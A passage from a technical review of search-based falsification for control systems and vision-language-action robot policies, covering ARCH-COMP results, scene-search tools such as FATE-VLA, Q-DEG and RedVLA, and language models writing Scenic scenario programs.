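The best comparison of falsifiers comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test or verify control systems. None of its falsification models is a manipulation task. The 2025 set had a car's automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, a levitating magnet, five cars following one another, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five synthetic models. None of these models involves a camera, and the inputs are signals such as throttle and brake.

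*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for seven tools and for uniform random sampling. Each tool makes ten attempts to break a requirement, because most of the methods involve chance, and can run up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows three requirements from the part in which teams chose the form of the input signals. "Top speed" is the familiar limit of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Under "Low revs", a car whose engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds must also stay below a speed of 50 for the first 8. Under "Car spacing", every pair of neighbouring cars must stay more than 7.5 apart. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed in brackets by the average number of simulations those attempts took.

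| Tool | Search method | Top speed | Low revs | Car spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniform sampling | 0 | 10 (251) | 7 (338) |
| ARIsTEO | Falsifies a simple surrogate, then checks the real model | 0 | 5 (397) | 7 (320) |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing on a partly hand-written score | 0 | 9 (192) | 10 (146) |
| FalCAuN | Learns a state machine and checks it | 10 (448) | 0 | 9 (1,019) |
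| FlexiFal | Decision tree that predicts the score | no result | 10 (265) | 10 (1,100) |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the requirement's parts, with CMA-ES | 5 (406) | 10 (172) | 10 (158) |
| FReaK | Learned, nearly linear model of the dynamics | 10 (5) | 10 (6) | 10 (111) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 0 | 9 (545) | 10 (232) |

Random sampling is a surprisingly strong baseline. On the low-revs rule, it succeeded more often than four of the seven tools. It found a counterexample in all ten attempts on 12 of the 18 requirements of this kind that have random-sampling results. Search helps when failures are rare. For example, the top-speed rule breaks when the driver holds the throttle almost fully open, which random throttle values hardly ever produce.

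Estimates of the share of the input space that fails are consistent with this. They come from Part-X, another method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, which splits the space into regions and fits a separate Gaussian process to each. Part-X estimated the failing share at no more than 0.07% for the top-speed rule, with 95% confidence. For a limit on engine speed, the estimate was between 9% and 18%, and random sampling found a violation after 7.6 simulations on average. Part-X found a violation of the top-speed rule in all ten attempts, after about 35 simulations on average, while Ψ-TaLiRo's other method never found one. The comparison was unequal because the other method had to share 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission requirements, while Part-X could use up to 2,000 on one.

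FReaK led on 20 of 21 requirements when Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, whose own falsifier uses a language model, ranked the 2025 tools by success rate and then by number of simulations. It uses a few runs to learn a model in which the system behaves almost linearly, then calculates which input should give the lowest score. This approach suits engines and cars. A robot arm is harder to approximate because its motion changes abruptly when the gripper touches something, and a policy that works from images adds a neural network to the control loop.

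Khandait and colleagues nevertheless declined to name a winner. Teams used different machines, some tools could not handle every requirement, and some needed tuning for each experiment. ATheNA's team, for instance, wrote its extra scores after reverse-engineering the models. Results also depend on the form of the input. When all tools had to use the same stepped signals, ForeSee found a violation of one fuel-control requirement in the first simulation of every attempt, while random sampling, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimisation never found one. For one of the five synthetic models, no tool found a violation.

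The organisers also replay the submitted counterexamples with an independent checker, which is good practice for robot tests too. In one case, the checker rejected throttle values of exactly 61.2 degrees, just outside the permitted range, because the export to a text file had rounded up slightly lower values. Similarly, a tester who saves a kitchen scene to the nearest centimetre may not be able to reproduce a failure that depends on a few millimetres.

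FReaK did not take part in the 2026 competition. The *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) again named no winner. One new entrant, CRLFal, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose each input as the simulation runs and rewards it for pushing the system towards a violation. It found a violation of the top-speed rule in all ten attempts, after 31 simulations on average. The same idea might suit the kitchen, since the simulated hand could react to the arm instead of following a preset path.

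### Evidence from robot arms

Far fewer experiments have compared these methods on manipulation. *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of eight manipulation tasks in NVIDIA's robot simulator, with controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning. It also introduced a falsifier for the benchmark, which the paper's 2024 conference version describes as the first to work with that simulator.

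The team compared random search with two optimisers. Dual annealing is a form of simulated annealing that adds local searches, and Nelder–Mead keeps a small cluster of points and repeatedly replaces the worst one. The team made 30 attempts with each method on each controller, with at most 300 simulations per attempt. Dual annealing did best overall and had a clear lead on most tasks, but on two tasks with one of the controllers it had one success fewer than random search. Nelder–Mead did poorly, probably because it got stuck in local dips in the score.

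The search found failures even in well-trained controllers, and a high reward in training did not guarantee that the robot would complete its task. The reward and the STL requirement measure different things, so a tester can't substitute one for the other.

*In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) reports counts of failures from tests that also ran in Isaac Sim. A Kinova arm had to move three cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet, guided by a neural network that located the boxes in an image from a fixed overhead camera. One version of the robot had a suction gripper, and the other had a gripper with two parallel fingers and handled smaller boxes. A test failed if a box ended up more than 5 degrees out of line or more than half its size from the target.

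The search used a genetic algorithm over ten numbers: the position and rotation of each box, and the brightness of the light. It began with 40 random scenes, then combined parts of promising ones, altered some values by 10% or moved a box somewhere else, and removed near-duplicates. It scored each scene by the vision network's error in position and angle, which it tried to maximize, rather than by an STL robustness value.

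The genetic algorithm and random search were each run five times per gripper, with about 220 tests per run. Each test took 280 to 310 seconds, so a run took 17 to 19 hours.

| Gripper | Search | Tests | Failures | Failures despite accurate vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction | Random | 1,093 | 532 (49%) | 22 |
| Suction | Genetic | 1,082 | 794 (73%) | 12 |
| Parallel fingers | Random | 1,100 | 27 (2.5%) | 18 |
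| Parallel fingers | Genetic | 1,084 | 34 (3.1%) | 22 |

With the suction gripper, the genetic algorithm found about 50% more failures than random search, and the failing layouts were more varied. But half of the random tests failed, so a tester would not need an optimiser to find a first counterexample. A good search would be most valuable with the parallel gripper, where failures were rare, but there the two methods differed by seven failures in about 1,100 tests, which could easily be chance.

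The last column shows how much the choice of score matters. With the suction gripper, the genetic algorithm found fewer cases than random search did where the robot failed even though the network had located the boxes accurately. The algorithm's score rewarded only vision errors, so it did not steer the search toward faults in the gripper or the motion control. A score based on how far each box ended up from its target would have covered these faults as well as vision errors.

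The high failure rate with the suction gripper also shows that testing a vision network on its own can be misleading. The network had scored 0.98 out of 1 for detection accuracy on separate synthetic images, yet the robot failed in about half of the random scenes. This may be partly because the boxes in the training images were rotated by at most 25 degrees, while the tests allowed up to 30.

Humeniuk and colleagues then retrained the networks on images from the failed and nearly failed tests and ran those scenes again. All but 2 of 1,397 passed with the suction gripper, and all but 2 of 206 with the parallel one. Since the networks had just trained on these scenes, the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on new ones. The remaining failures exposed two faults that better vision could not fix. The arm sometimes shook just before it put a box down, and the parallel gripper could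 not get its fingers between boxes that stood close together.

The retrained networks, which were trained without real images, also did better on photographs of the real set-up than networks trained only on real images. They scored 0.91 against 0.80 for the suction gripper's boxes, and 0.82 against 0.75 for the other gripper's. This comparison covers only detection, so it doesn't show whether a real arm would have failed in the scenes the search found.

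## Searching for failures of policies that follow instructions in words

Humeniuk and colleagues could score each scene by the error of the robot's vision network. A VLA model has no separate vision output to score, because one network turns images and an instruction into movements. A tester can still compute margins from the simulator's record, as in the kitchen requirement, but has to define them for each instruction. Most tests of VLA models instead rely on the benchmark's own success check, which returns only pass or fail.

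### What a pass/fail result hides

When a robot has to put a bowl in a cabinet's bottom drawer and close the drawer, LIBERO checks at the end of the run whether the bowl is in the drawer and the drawer is closed. Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026) point out in *MANGO* that such checks don't distinguish between very different failures. A robot that cannot open a fridge gets the same result as one that opens it and then drops the bottle. The checks can also count lucky outcomes as successes. In some runs, the robot dropped the object beside the cabinet and then pushed it inside by closing the door.

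Search methods that rely on a graded score get little guidance when scenes only pass or fail. The cross-entropy method keeps the lowest-scoring scenes in each batch of eight, but if all eight pass, they tie. When 5% of scenes fail, this happens in about two out of three batches. Simulated annealing accepts every move from one passing scene to another, so it searches at random until it finds a failure.

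Recording how far the robot got recovers some of the lost information. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes tests in which a real arm had to put a ball in a basket, and divides each run into four stages: the arm started, reached the ball, carried it and delivered it. In 200 runs, one version of π0.5 reached the ball 177 times, carried it 135 times and delivered it 130 times, so most of its failures happened at the grasp. SmolVLA, a smaller model, never started moving in 94 of its 200 runs. In the kitchen test, a run could score 0 if the arm never moved, 1 if the gripper reached the mug, 2 if it lifted the mug and 3 if it delivered it. A search could then rank scenes where the arm never reaches the mug first, scenes where it drops the mug second and scenes where it succeeds last.

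Valle and colleagues automatically generate separate checks for each step of a task, such as opening the fridge or picking up the bottle. On two benchmarks, these detected about as many failures as the usual end-of-run checks and also identified the step that went wrong. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models watch videos of robots and grade successful runs as high, medium or low quality. Such grades would help a search distinguish clumsy successes from clean ones. However, the models' confidence was a poor indicator of whether their verdicts were right.

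### Why the same scene can pass and fail

*Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) explains how random noise changes the outcome in policies that turn noise into movements. Two draws of noise produce slightly different first movements. The camera images then differ too, which makes the next movements differ more. Over a long task, one run can succeed and the other fail, even though both began in the same scene.

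The effect is large at the sample sizes testers normally use. In the GR00T-N1.5 experiment from *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, with ten attempts per scene, one saved version of the model succeeded between 34% and 42% of the time across the repeats, and a weaker one between 12% and 28%.

Real arms vary in the same way. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* reports pairs of tests in which the same trained policy faced the same ten ball positions. The result changed between success and failure at 40 of 120 positions, and about 44 would have changed if position had made no difference. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that the scene caused the failure.

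A tester can make the search easier by fixing the policy's random seed, so that each scene has a single outcome again, but a counterexample may then depend on one unlucky draw of noise. Fixing the seed also does not guarantee repeatable results. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes a re-run of a published model with its official seeds and scripts. The scores on three tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27%. Small differences in lighting and shadows between runs may partly explain this.

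The alternative is to run each scene several times and score it by the share of runs that fail. Four rollouts per scene give five possible scores instead of two, though each score is only a rough estimate of the scene's failure rate. A budget of 200 rollouts then covers 50 scenes instead of 200.

### Random scenes as the starting point

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, is one of the earliest tools for generating VLA test scenes. It varies the type, position and orientation of the objects named in the instruction; the number, type, position and orientation of other objects; the brightness of the light; and the position and orientation of the camera.

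To build a scene, VLATest picks target objects at random and checks them against a handwritten list of impossible combinations, such as an apple inside a drinks can. It places the objects at least 15 cm apart, adds distracting objects, and can then change the lighting and the camera. It does not use earlier results to generate the next scene.

The team tested seven models on 18,604 scenes, in 78,604 simulated runs that took more than 580 GPU hours. With 1,000 scenes per task, the models on average picked up the right object in 12.8% of runs, moved one object near another in 6.0%, put one on top of another in 1.2%, and put one inside another in 0.5%. These models date from 2022 to 2024 and newer ones do much better, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. The effects of individual factors are more useful to a tester. For example, adding four distracting objects cut the average success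 rate for picking up an object from 17.3% to 8.3%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the scene from each of the 1,434 successful runs three times, with the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer. The models succeeded in 61.3% of these runs. When the team instead moved the camera by up to 5 cm and turned it by up to 5 degrees about each axis, the models succeeded in only 34.0%. LIBERO-Infinity, the tool that writes Scenic programs for LIBERO tasks, allows camera shifts twice as large and tilts three times as large, so a tester who uses its full range should expect the camera to cause many of the failures.

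Part of each drop may be variation between runs. Each model was tested only on scenes where it had already succeeded once, and it would probably fail some of them on a second attempt even if nothing changed. This matters most for the two Octo models, which generate movements from random noise. They kept only 17% and 19% of their successes under changed light, compared with 78% for OpenVLA. Running the unchanged scenes again would show how much of each drop comes from the light.

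About seven in eight pick-up scenes failed, so a better search method would have added little. Wang and colleagues still suggested search-based generation as a next step, and it became more worthwhile as the models improved.

### Predicting which scenes will fail

Kanwal and colleagues took that step with FATE-VLA. The scenes of its picking task vary in which of seven objects is present, where it is placed within a 45 by 40 cm area, and how it is oriented.

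The search begins with adaptive random testing, which spreads out the tests. It draws a set of random candidate scenes and runs the one farthest from its nearest already-tested scene. Once the results include at least one success and one failure, the search trains a surrogate model to predict whether the policy will fail in an untested scene, and retrains it after every run. In the best-performing versions, the surrogate is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 150 decision trees. Decision trees suit the problem because they can split scenes by type of object as easily as by position.

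In the weighted version of FATE-VLA, the search then draws new candidates, some of them close to earlier failures, and runs the one with the highest score:

score = α × predicted probability of failure + (1 − α) × novelty

Novelty is the distance to the nearest tested scene, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weight α is the current test's number divided by the total number of tests planned, capped at 0.85. The search therefore explores at first and later concentrates on likely failures.

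Suppose a tester applies this to the kitchen with a budget of 200 tests. Candidate A puts the mug near several earlier failures, so its predicted probability of failure is 0.8 and its novelty is 0.2. Candidate B puts the mug in a little-tested corner, with a predicted probability of 0.3 and a novelty of 0.7. At test 40, α is 0.2, so A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.62, and the search runs B. At test 160, α is 0.8. A now scores 0.68 and B scores 0.38, so the search runs A.

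The sorted version ranks the candidates by novelty, without a combined score, and runs the most novel one that the surrogate predicts will fail. If the surrogate predicts no failures, the sorted version runs the most novel candidate.

Kanwal and colleagues tested four models, with 200 scenes per search and ten searches per method. The table gives the median percentage of scenes that failed.

| Model | Random | Spread out, no surrogate | Sorted | Weighted |
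|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 68.8 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 |

GR00T-N1.6 had a success rate of 64.4% on the random scenes and 34.7% on the sorted version. Spreading out the tests without a surrogate raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, so predicting failures accounts for nearly all of the increase. The search was unnecessary for OpenVLA, which failed almost everywhere.

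For GR00T-N1.6, the sorted search raised the number of failures in 200 tests from about 71 with random sampling to about 131. This hardly helps a tester who needs only one counterexample, because random sampling finds one in about three tests. The larger set of failures is more useful for working out which objects and positions cause them, and the weighted version looks better for that. Its failures involved 97.1% of the objects, compared with 95.7% for random sampling and 84.8% for the sorted version. The sorted version found slightly more failures than the weighted version but typically missed about one of the seven objects.

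FATE-VLA runs each scene only once, so its surrogate is trained on results that might change if the scene were run again. The forest reduces this noise somewhat by pooling similar scenes. Repeating the whole search ten times makes the overall failure rates more reliable but doesn't show whether a particular scene fails regularly.

### Collecting failures that differ from one another

A search that only counts failures can return many versions of the same failure. Quality-diversity search avoids this by dividing the possible cases into cells and searching each cell for a scene where the policy fails. The collection of scenes is called an archive. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to VLA models with a method called Q-DEG.

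Q-DEG describes a scene with 25 numbers. Fifteen set the position and orientation of the camera, the position of the light, the background colour of the table and the colour of reflections. The other ten are the coordinates of objects on the table. The optimiser CMA-ES generates eight scenes at a time.

Some proposals no longer match the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the mug next to the kettle", "next to" means within 15 cm, and a proposal puts the two 35 cm apart. Q-DEG repairs the scene by finding the valid arrangement with the smallest total squared change. Here it would move the mug and the kettle 10 cm each towards the other, because moving the mug alone by 20 cm gives a larger squared change. Q-DEG also subtracts the squared change from the score it passes to CMA-ES, to steer the search towards scenes that need less repair.

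Repair keeps draws that Scenic's rejection sampling would discard, but it changes the distribution of scenes. Many repaired scenes end up exactly at the limit, with the mug 15 cm from the kettle. That matters little when searching for failures, but a failure rate computed from such scenes would give too much weight to that distance.

The policy then attempts each scene four times. The scene's score is the share of attempts that fail, but a scene scores 0 if all four fail. Zhao and colleagues exclude these scenes because they want to train the policy on its own successes, and these scenes have none. The rule also removes scenes in which the task is impossible.

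The exclusion has a side effect on the search. If a scene's true failure rate is p, all four attempts fail with probability p⁴, so its average score is

p − p⁴.

The average score is highest when p is about 0.63. A scene that fails 90% of the time averages 0.24, about the same as one that fails 25% of the time. The rule makes sense for collecting training data but is a poor choice for a safety test, because a kitchen scene in which the arm hits the person's hand every time would score the same as one in which it never does. A safety tester could keep scenes that always fail and confirm that the task is possible in another way, such as by having a person steer the simulated arm.

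Q-DEG sorts scenes into cells using the activity in the model's last hidden layer at the start of a run, which reflects how the model processes its first view of the scene. It reduces these thousands of values to two and divides the resulting plane into a 100-by-100 grid. The two values capture only about half of the variation, so scenes that the model processes differently can still share a cell.

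CMA-ES receives the scene's score minus a threshold for its cell. The threshold starts at 0, and each time a scene scores above it, it rises by a tenth of the difference. Suppose three scenes in a row land in the same cell, and each fails in three of four attempts. Before any deduction for repair, CMA-ES receives 0.75 for the first, about 0.68 for the second and about 0.61 for the third. It would still receive 0.75 for a scene with the same failure rate in an empty cell, so the search gradually moves to new kinds of failure. The thresholds also help break ties, which arise because scores can take so few values.

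Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random sampling around the standard scenes and with CMA-ES that optimised the failure rate alone. They tested π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten pick-and-place tasks. Each method had 3,200 rollouts per model, enough for 800 scenes. They counted the scenes in which the policy both failed and succeeded at least once.

For π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, plain CMA-ES found about as many of these scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG's scenes looked more varied for all three models. For π0.5, the most robust of the three, Q-DEG also found the most scenes, plausibly because it can build on unusual scenes to find failures that a narrower search never reaches.

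A fourth method drew each parameter uniformly from its whole permitted range. It found no scenes with mixed results for π0-FAST, an average of 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5, because the policies failed every attempt in most scenes.

### What training on the failures gained and cost

Q-DEG saves the shortest successful run from each scene where some runs succeeded and others failed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on these runs, adding a tenth of its original training data to limit forgetting. They held out a fifth of the scenes from each search for testing. The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning, in percent.

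| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO-Spatial | 96.8 → 89.6 | 96.2 → 93.8 | 98.4 → 95.6 |
| Found by random sampling | 29.2 → 48.7 | 56.3 → 78.1 | 77.4 → 88.1 |
| Found by CMA-ES | 27.9 → 29.8 | 45.8 → 75.8 | 55.0 → 58.0 |
| Found by Q-DEG | 54.8 → 56.1 | 47.2 → 69.1 | 38.0 → 81.8 |

After fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes, all three models did worse on the standard tasks. π0-FAST's success rate, for example, fell from 96.8% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning on the randomly sampled scenes instead reduced success more for π0-FAST, to 68.6%, and for π0.5, to 85.6%, but slightly less for OpenVLA-OFT.

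The gains were also uneven. OpenVLA-OFT improved by more than 20 points on all three sets of difficult scenes. π0.5 more than doubled its success on Q-DEG's own scenes but gained only 3 points on those from CMA-ES. π0-FAST gained less than 2 points on either set. Scenes from the same search resemble the training scenes, so success on them can exaggerate the improvement. A tester who retrains a policy should therefore also test it on the original tasks and on scenes from a different search.

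The team then tried the approach on a real Kinova arm with two tasks, reaching a bowl in the centre of the table and reaching one next to a plate. They started with a version of π0.5 trained on 40 simulated demonstrations per task, and each search used 832 simulated rollouts. For a fair comparison, they gave the baseline model the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

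The model fine-tuned with Q-DEG moved its gripper to the correct bowl more consistently than the others. The baseline and the models trained with the other two searches often moved to the same wrong places, such as an empty area near the bowl. This is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass because the gripper only had to be around the bowl's rim within three minutes and did not have to lift it. With 20 attempts, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%. The trials measured the benefit of the training but did not test whether the failures found in simulation recur on the real arm.

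### Adding one hazardous object

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for unsafe behaviour instead of failed tasks. It starts with a scene that the robot normally handles well and adds one object that could lead to harm, such as something fragile or sharp, while keeping the instruction the same and the task possible. After each run, it uses the arm's recorded path to adjust the object's position, and it stops when the unsafe behaviour occurs.

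The search can use the recorded path to work out which way to move the object even when nothing unsafe has happened, which it could not do with a pass/fail result. It also moves only one object across a flat surface, whereas Q-DEG has to search over 25 numbers. This helps to explain why ten rounds of adjustment were enough.

In tests on LIBERO tasks with six models, the resulting scenes produced the targeted unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of runs for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5, with the other four in between. In most of the unsafe runs, the robot was handling the objects in its task rather than simply losing control. OpenVLA's rate may be lower partly because it gets less done. It completed 76.5% of the original tasks, while its successor OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% and had an unsafe rate of 90.5%.

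In a small check on real Franka arms, with ten trials per task, the rate was above 80%. Zhang and colleagues also used the simulated runs to train a monitor that stops the robot when it detects danger. On tasks it was trained on, the monitor cut the unsafe rate from 90.9% to 31.4% but lowered success in ordinary scenes by about 4 percentage points. On two new tasks, it cut the unsafe rate from 98.3% to 46.7% and lowered success by 10 points.

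### A list of parameters instead of a program

VLATest, FATE-VLA, Q-DEG and RedVLA describe scenes with lists of parameters rather than a scenario language. Lists are convenient for search because a random forest or CMA-ES can use them directly as input, and the distance between two scenes is easy to compute.

But a list of parameter ranges leaves out much of what a scenario program makes explicit. Q-DEG's repair rules and VLATest's impossible combinations are separate from the list, so a colleague who reads only the ranges will miss them. In a Scenic program, such conditions appear next to the objects they apply to. One program in the driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) includes ranges for a car's target speed and braking force in its description of the traffic situation, so a single text covers many related tests. Ranges alone also do not show how often each scene occurs in real use.

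The two approaches can be combined. The values a tester marks with `VerifaiRange` in a Scenic program form a list, and a search like FATE-VLA's could choose those values while Scenic checks the requirements. The kitchen test would need both, because all four systems set up the scene before the robot moves and don't change it afterward, while the Scenic program includes the person's reaching hand.

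## Having a language model write the scenarios

To write a Scenic program for the kitchen, a tester needs to know both Scenic and what happens in kitchens. A language model can help with both. Its training text includes many descriptions of meals and accidents, so a request for "a busy breakfast table" can produce a spoon standing in the mug, a milk carton next to the kettle and a second person reaching for the toast. A generator that picks objects at random from a list would rarely produce this combination.

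But language models are a poor source of random numbers. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to furnish simulated rooms. The agents tended to choose round values, such as 1 m from a wall or a turn of 90 degrees, so the system adds random noise to their placements. For small objects, the noise normally has a standard deviation of 1 cm in position and 3 degrees in rotation.

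Having a language model write a scenario program has three advantages over asking it for a hundred scenes one by one. The model can write the mug's weight as `Range(0.2, 0.5)` kg, and Scenic samples weights from that range. A colleague can read the range and question it, Scenic reports syntax errors, and running the program again with the same random seed reproduces the same scenes.

### The repair loop

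Language models have far less Scenic than Python in their training text, so their first attempt at a program may not run. The usual remedy is to send the error message back to the model. Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes (2023), in *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models*, built an early system of this kind with GPT-4:

1. The user describes a driving scenario in one or two sentences. The system adds about 12 example programs with their descriptions.
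2. GPT-4 writes a Scenic program.
3. Scenic compiles the program, samples a scene and runs it in the simulator CARLA.
4. If any of this fails, the system sends the error message to GPT-4 and asks for a new version. It makes at most five queries per round.
5. Once a program runs, the user watches several scenes and either accepts the program or comments on what is wrong, which starts another round. There are at most five rounds.

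The system produced an acceptable program for 8 of 16 test scenarios. Five succeeded on the first query and three on the second, and further queries and comments added no successes. One of the three researchers acted as the user, so people who don't know Scenic might do worse.

In one of the failed cases, a car turning left had to brake for a pedestrian on a crossing. The first program ran without errors, but the pedestrian walked parallel to the car on its right, where the two could not collide. After a comment from the user, GPT-4 moved the pedestrian to the left, but the pedestrian started in the road instead of on the pavement. The car stopped but set off again too soon, usually causing a collision. After the next comment, the car stopped and never moved again, and the final version did not run.

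The automatic part of the loop could not have caught the first mistake, a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, because it reacts only to errors that stop a program from running. Compiling exposes invented names and bad syntax. Sampling exposes constraints that contradict each other or are so tight that Scenic reaches its limit on draws.

Automatic repair can also make a program worse. If Scenic runs out of draws because the mug has to stand very close to the kettle, the easiest way for the model to remove the error is to delete that requirement. The tester should therefore compare the `require` lines before and after each repair. Scenic programs can contain ordinary Python code, so it is safer to run model-written ones in an isolated environment.

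### How many programs run, and how many are right

Most of the later evidence also comes from driving. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, tested 13 models on 30 descriptions from a collection of 146 Scenic programs. The results depended heavily on the prompt, as these figures for GPT-4o show:

| Contents of the prompt | Programs that compiled | Programs that produced a simulation | Cost per program |
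|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0% | 0% | 0.2 cents |
| Description and three examples | 37% | 20% | 0.8 cents |
| Description and the three most similar examples | 67% | 60% | 0.8 cents |
| The same, plus documentation and reasoning steps | 87% | 70% | 2.0 cents |

Some of the benefit of similar examples may come from near-copies, since 29 of the 146 programs share a template. Even so, a tester who wants kitchen programs should collect a few good ones first and put the closest matches in the prompt.

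Neither rate measures whether a program matches its description. Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that a file containing only comments would compile, so they asked 11 researchers with automotive experience to rate the simulations from five of the models. GPT-4o did best with 52.8 out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. Much of this gap comes from ten descriptions for which GPT-4o produced no simulation. If those counted as zero, the other 20 averaged about 79. Across the five models, the combined score fell from 337 out of 500 for easy scenarios to 120 for hard ones, which tended to have longer programs with more custom behaviours and moving agents.

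The smallest model in the expert study was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. In the automatic tests, 90% of its programs compiled and 83% produced a simulation, more than for any other model. But its simulations were among the least faithful, often leaving out key elements or adding things that were not in the description. Bauerfeind and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model of the same size wrote programs that compiled 99.9% of the time but produced a simulation only 58.7% of the time.

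These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones write much better code, so fewer programs should fail to run. However, a model can still misread the description and write a valid program for the wrong scenario.

The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* used a simpler method. Its developers summarised each California collision report in a paragraph, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the summaries into Scenic programs. The prompt explained how a Scenic program is organised, listed the main syntax and gave a few examples. Each program took about 30 seconds and usually needed only minor manual corrections. The remaining errors mostly involved complicated spatial relations and behaviours, which had also caused trouble in 2023.

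The benchmark has 27 of these near-accident scenarios and 200 ordinary ones. A template-based generator produced the ordinary ones without a language model. The developers ran two simulated drivers on both sets and scored each run's error from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the more important traffic rules. The table shows the average errors.

| Driver | Pedestrians or cyclists present | Ordinary scenarios | Near-accident scenarios |
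|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | No | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Learned | No | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Rule-based | Yes | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Learned | Yes | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The near-accident scenarios were harder in three of the four comparisons, which is a good reason to start from records of real mishaps. For a kitchen robot, these could be reports of burns and broken crockery. The language model helps mainly by making it easy to turn such reports into programs.

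### Programs from narrated demonstrations

Some behaviour is easier to show than to describe. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which users put on a mixed-reality headset, act out a behaviour and explain it aloud. A vision-language model then writes a Scenic program from video frames, a transcript with the user's actions inserted where they occurred, and a list of permitted actions and conditions. Users check the program without seeing code, by looking at a diagram of its decisions and watching replays in which a figure carries out the behaviour and explains each step.

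Twenty experienced soccer players taught the system tactics such as luring a defender away. The players rated the first programs' behavior 70% correct on average. The decision diagrams contained 77% of the elements the players wanted. Most players then gave one round of feedback, which raised the diagrams' completeness by an average of 17 percentage points among the 12 players compared. Correctness rose by 7 points, which could be due to chance.

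Seven of the 20 players saw no improvement on either measure. In four of these cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never became true. In two, the feedback relied on earlier instructions that the repair prompt had left out. In the last case, the player ended with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short.

The model also left out details that players showed but did not mention. In one demonstration, a player moved to the side of the field while staying close to a teammate. The resulting program sent the player to the side but allowed positions far from the teammate. Someone who acts out a reach in the kitchen should therefore not only stop but also say "I stop when the gripper gets close."

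A small test in a simulated factory is closer to a kitchen setting. Three people created scenes in which a worker raises a hand and a mobile robot fetches a box in response, and all three ended up with accurate programs. The system relies on ready-made actions such as grasping, so it can specify when a person reaches and for what, but not exactly how the fingers move.

### A kitchen program that runs but means the wrong thing

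Suppose a tester gives a model this description: "The mug stands just in front of the kettle. Once the arm has picked up the mug, the person reaches for the kettle." The model might return a program with these lines:

```
mug = new Mug ahead of kettle by 0.02, on table

behavior ReachAfterPickup(goal):
    do Rest() until (distance from gripper to mug) < 0.02
    do MoveHandTo(goal)
```

The program runs but contains two mistakes. The first is the mug's position. Scenic interprets `ahead of` according to the direction the kettle faces, which by default is along the positive y axis. In the kitchen program, that direction is towards the person and away from the camera, so the mug is behind the kettle from the camera's viewpoint. When the kettle is straight in front of the camera, it hides the mug completely, and the policy may fail simply because the mug isn't visible.

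The soft requirement that the camera can see the mug makes this mistake harder to notice. Because of it, Scenic usually discards scenes in which the mug is hidden and keeps those in which the kettle stands off to one side. The mug is then partly visible in most scenes, but it is still on the wrong side of the kettle, and the kettle is rarely in the middle of the camera's view.

The second mistake is more dangerous because it makes the robot look safe. Scenic measures distances between centres, and a gripper holding the mug from the side or from above normally keeps its centre more than 2 cm from the mug's. The condition therefore never becomes true, and the hand never moves. The arm stays well clear of the resting hand in every run, so the falsifier finds no counterexample however long it searches.

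The corrected lines put the mug on the camera's side and start the reach when the mug has risen 5 cm:

```
mug = new Mug behind kettle by 0.02, on table

behavior ReachAfterPickup(goal):
    do Rest() until mug.position.z > 0.85
    do MoveHandTo(goal)
```

To catch the first mistake, the tester can write a simple fact that the description implies and check it in 100 sampled scenes. Here the mug's y coordinate should always be smaller than the kettle's, and the original program fails this check every time. It is best for the tester to write the check, because a model that has misread "in front of" once may do so again and produce a check that agrees with the faulty program.

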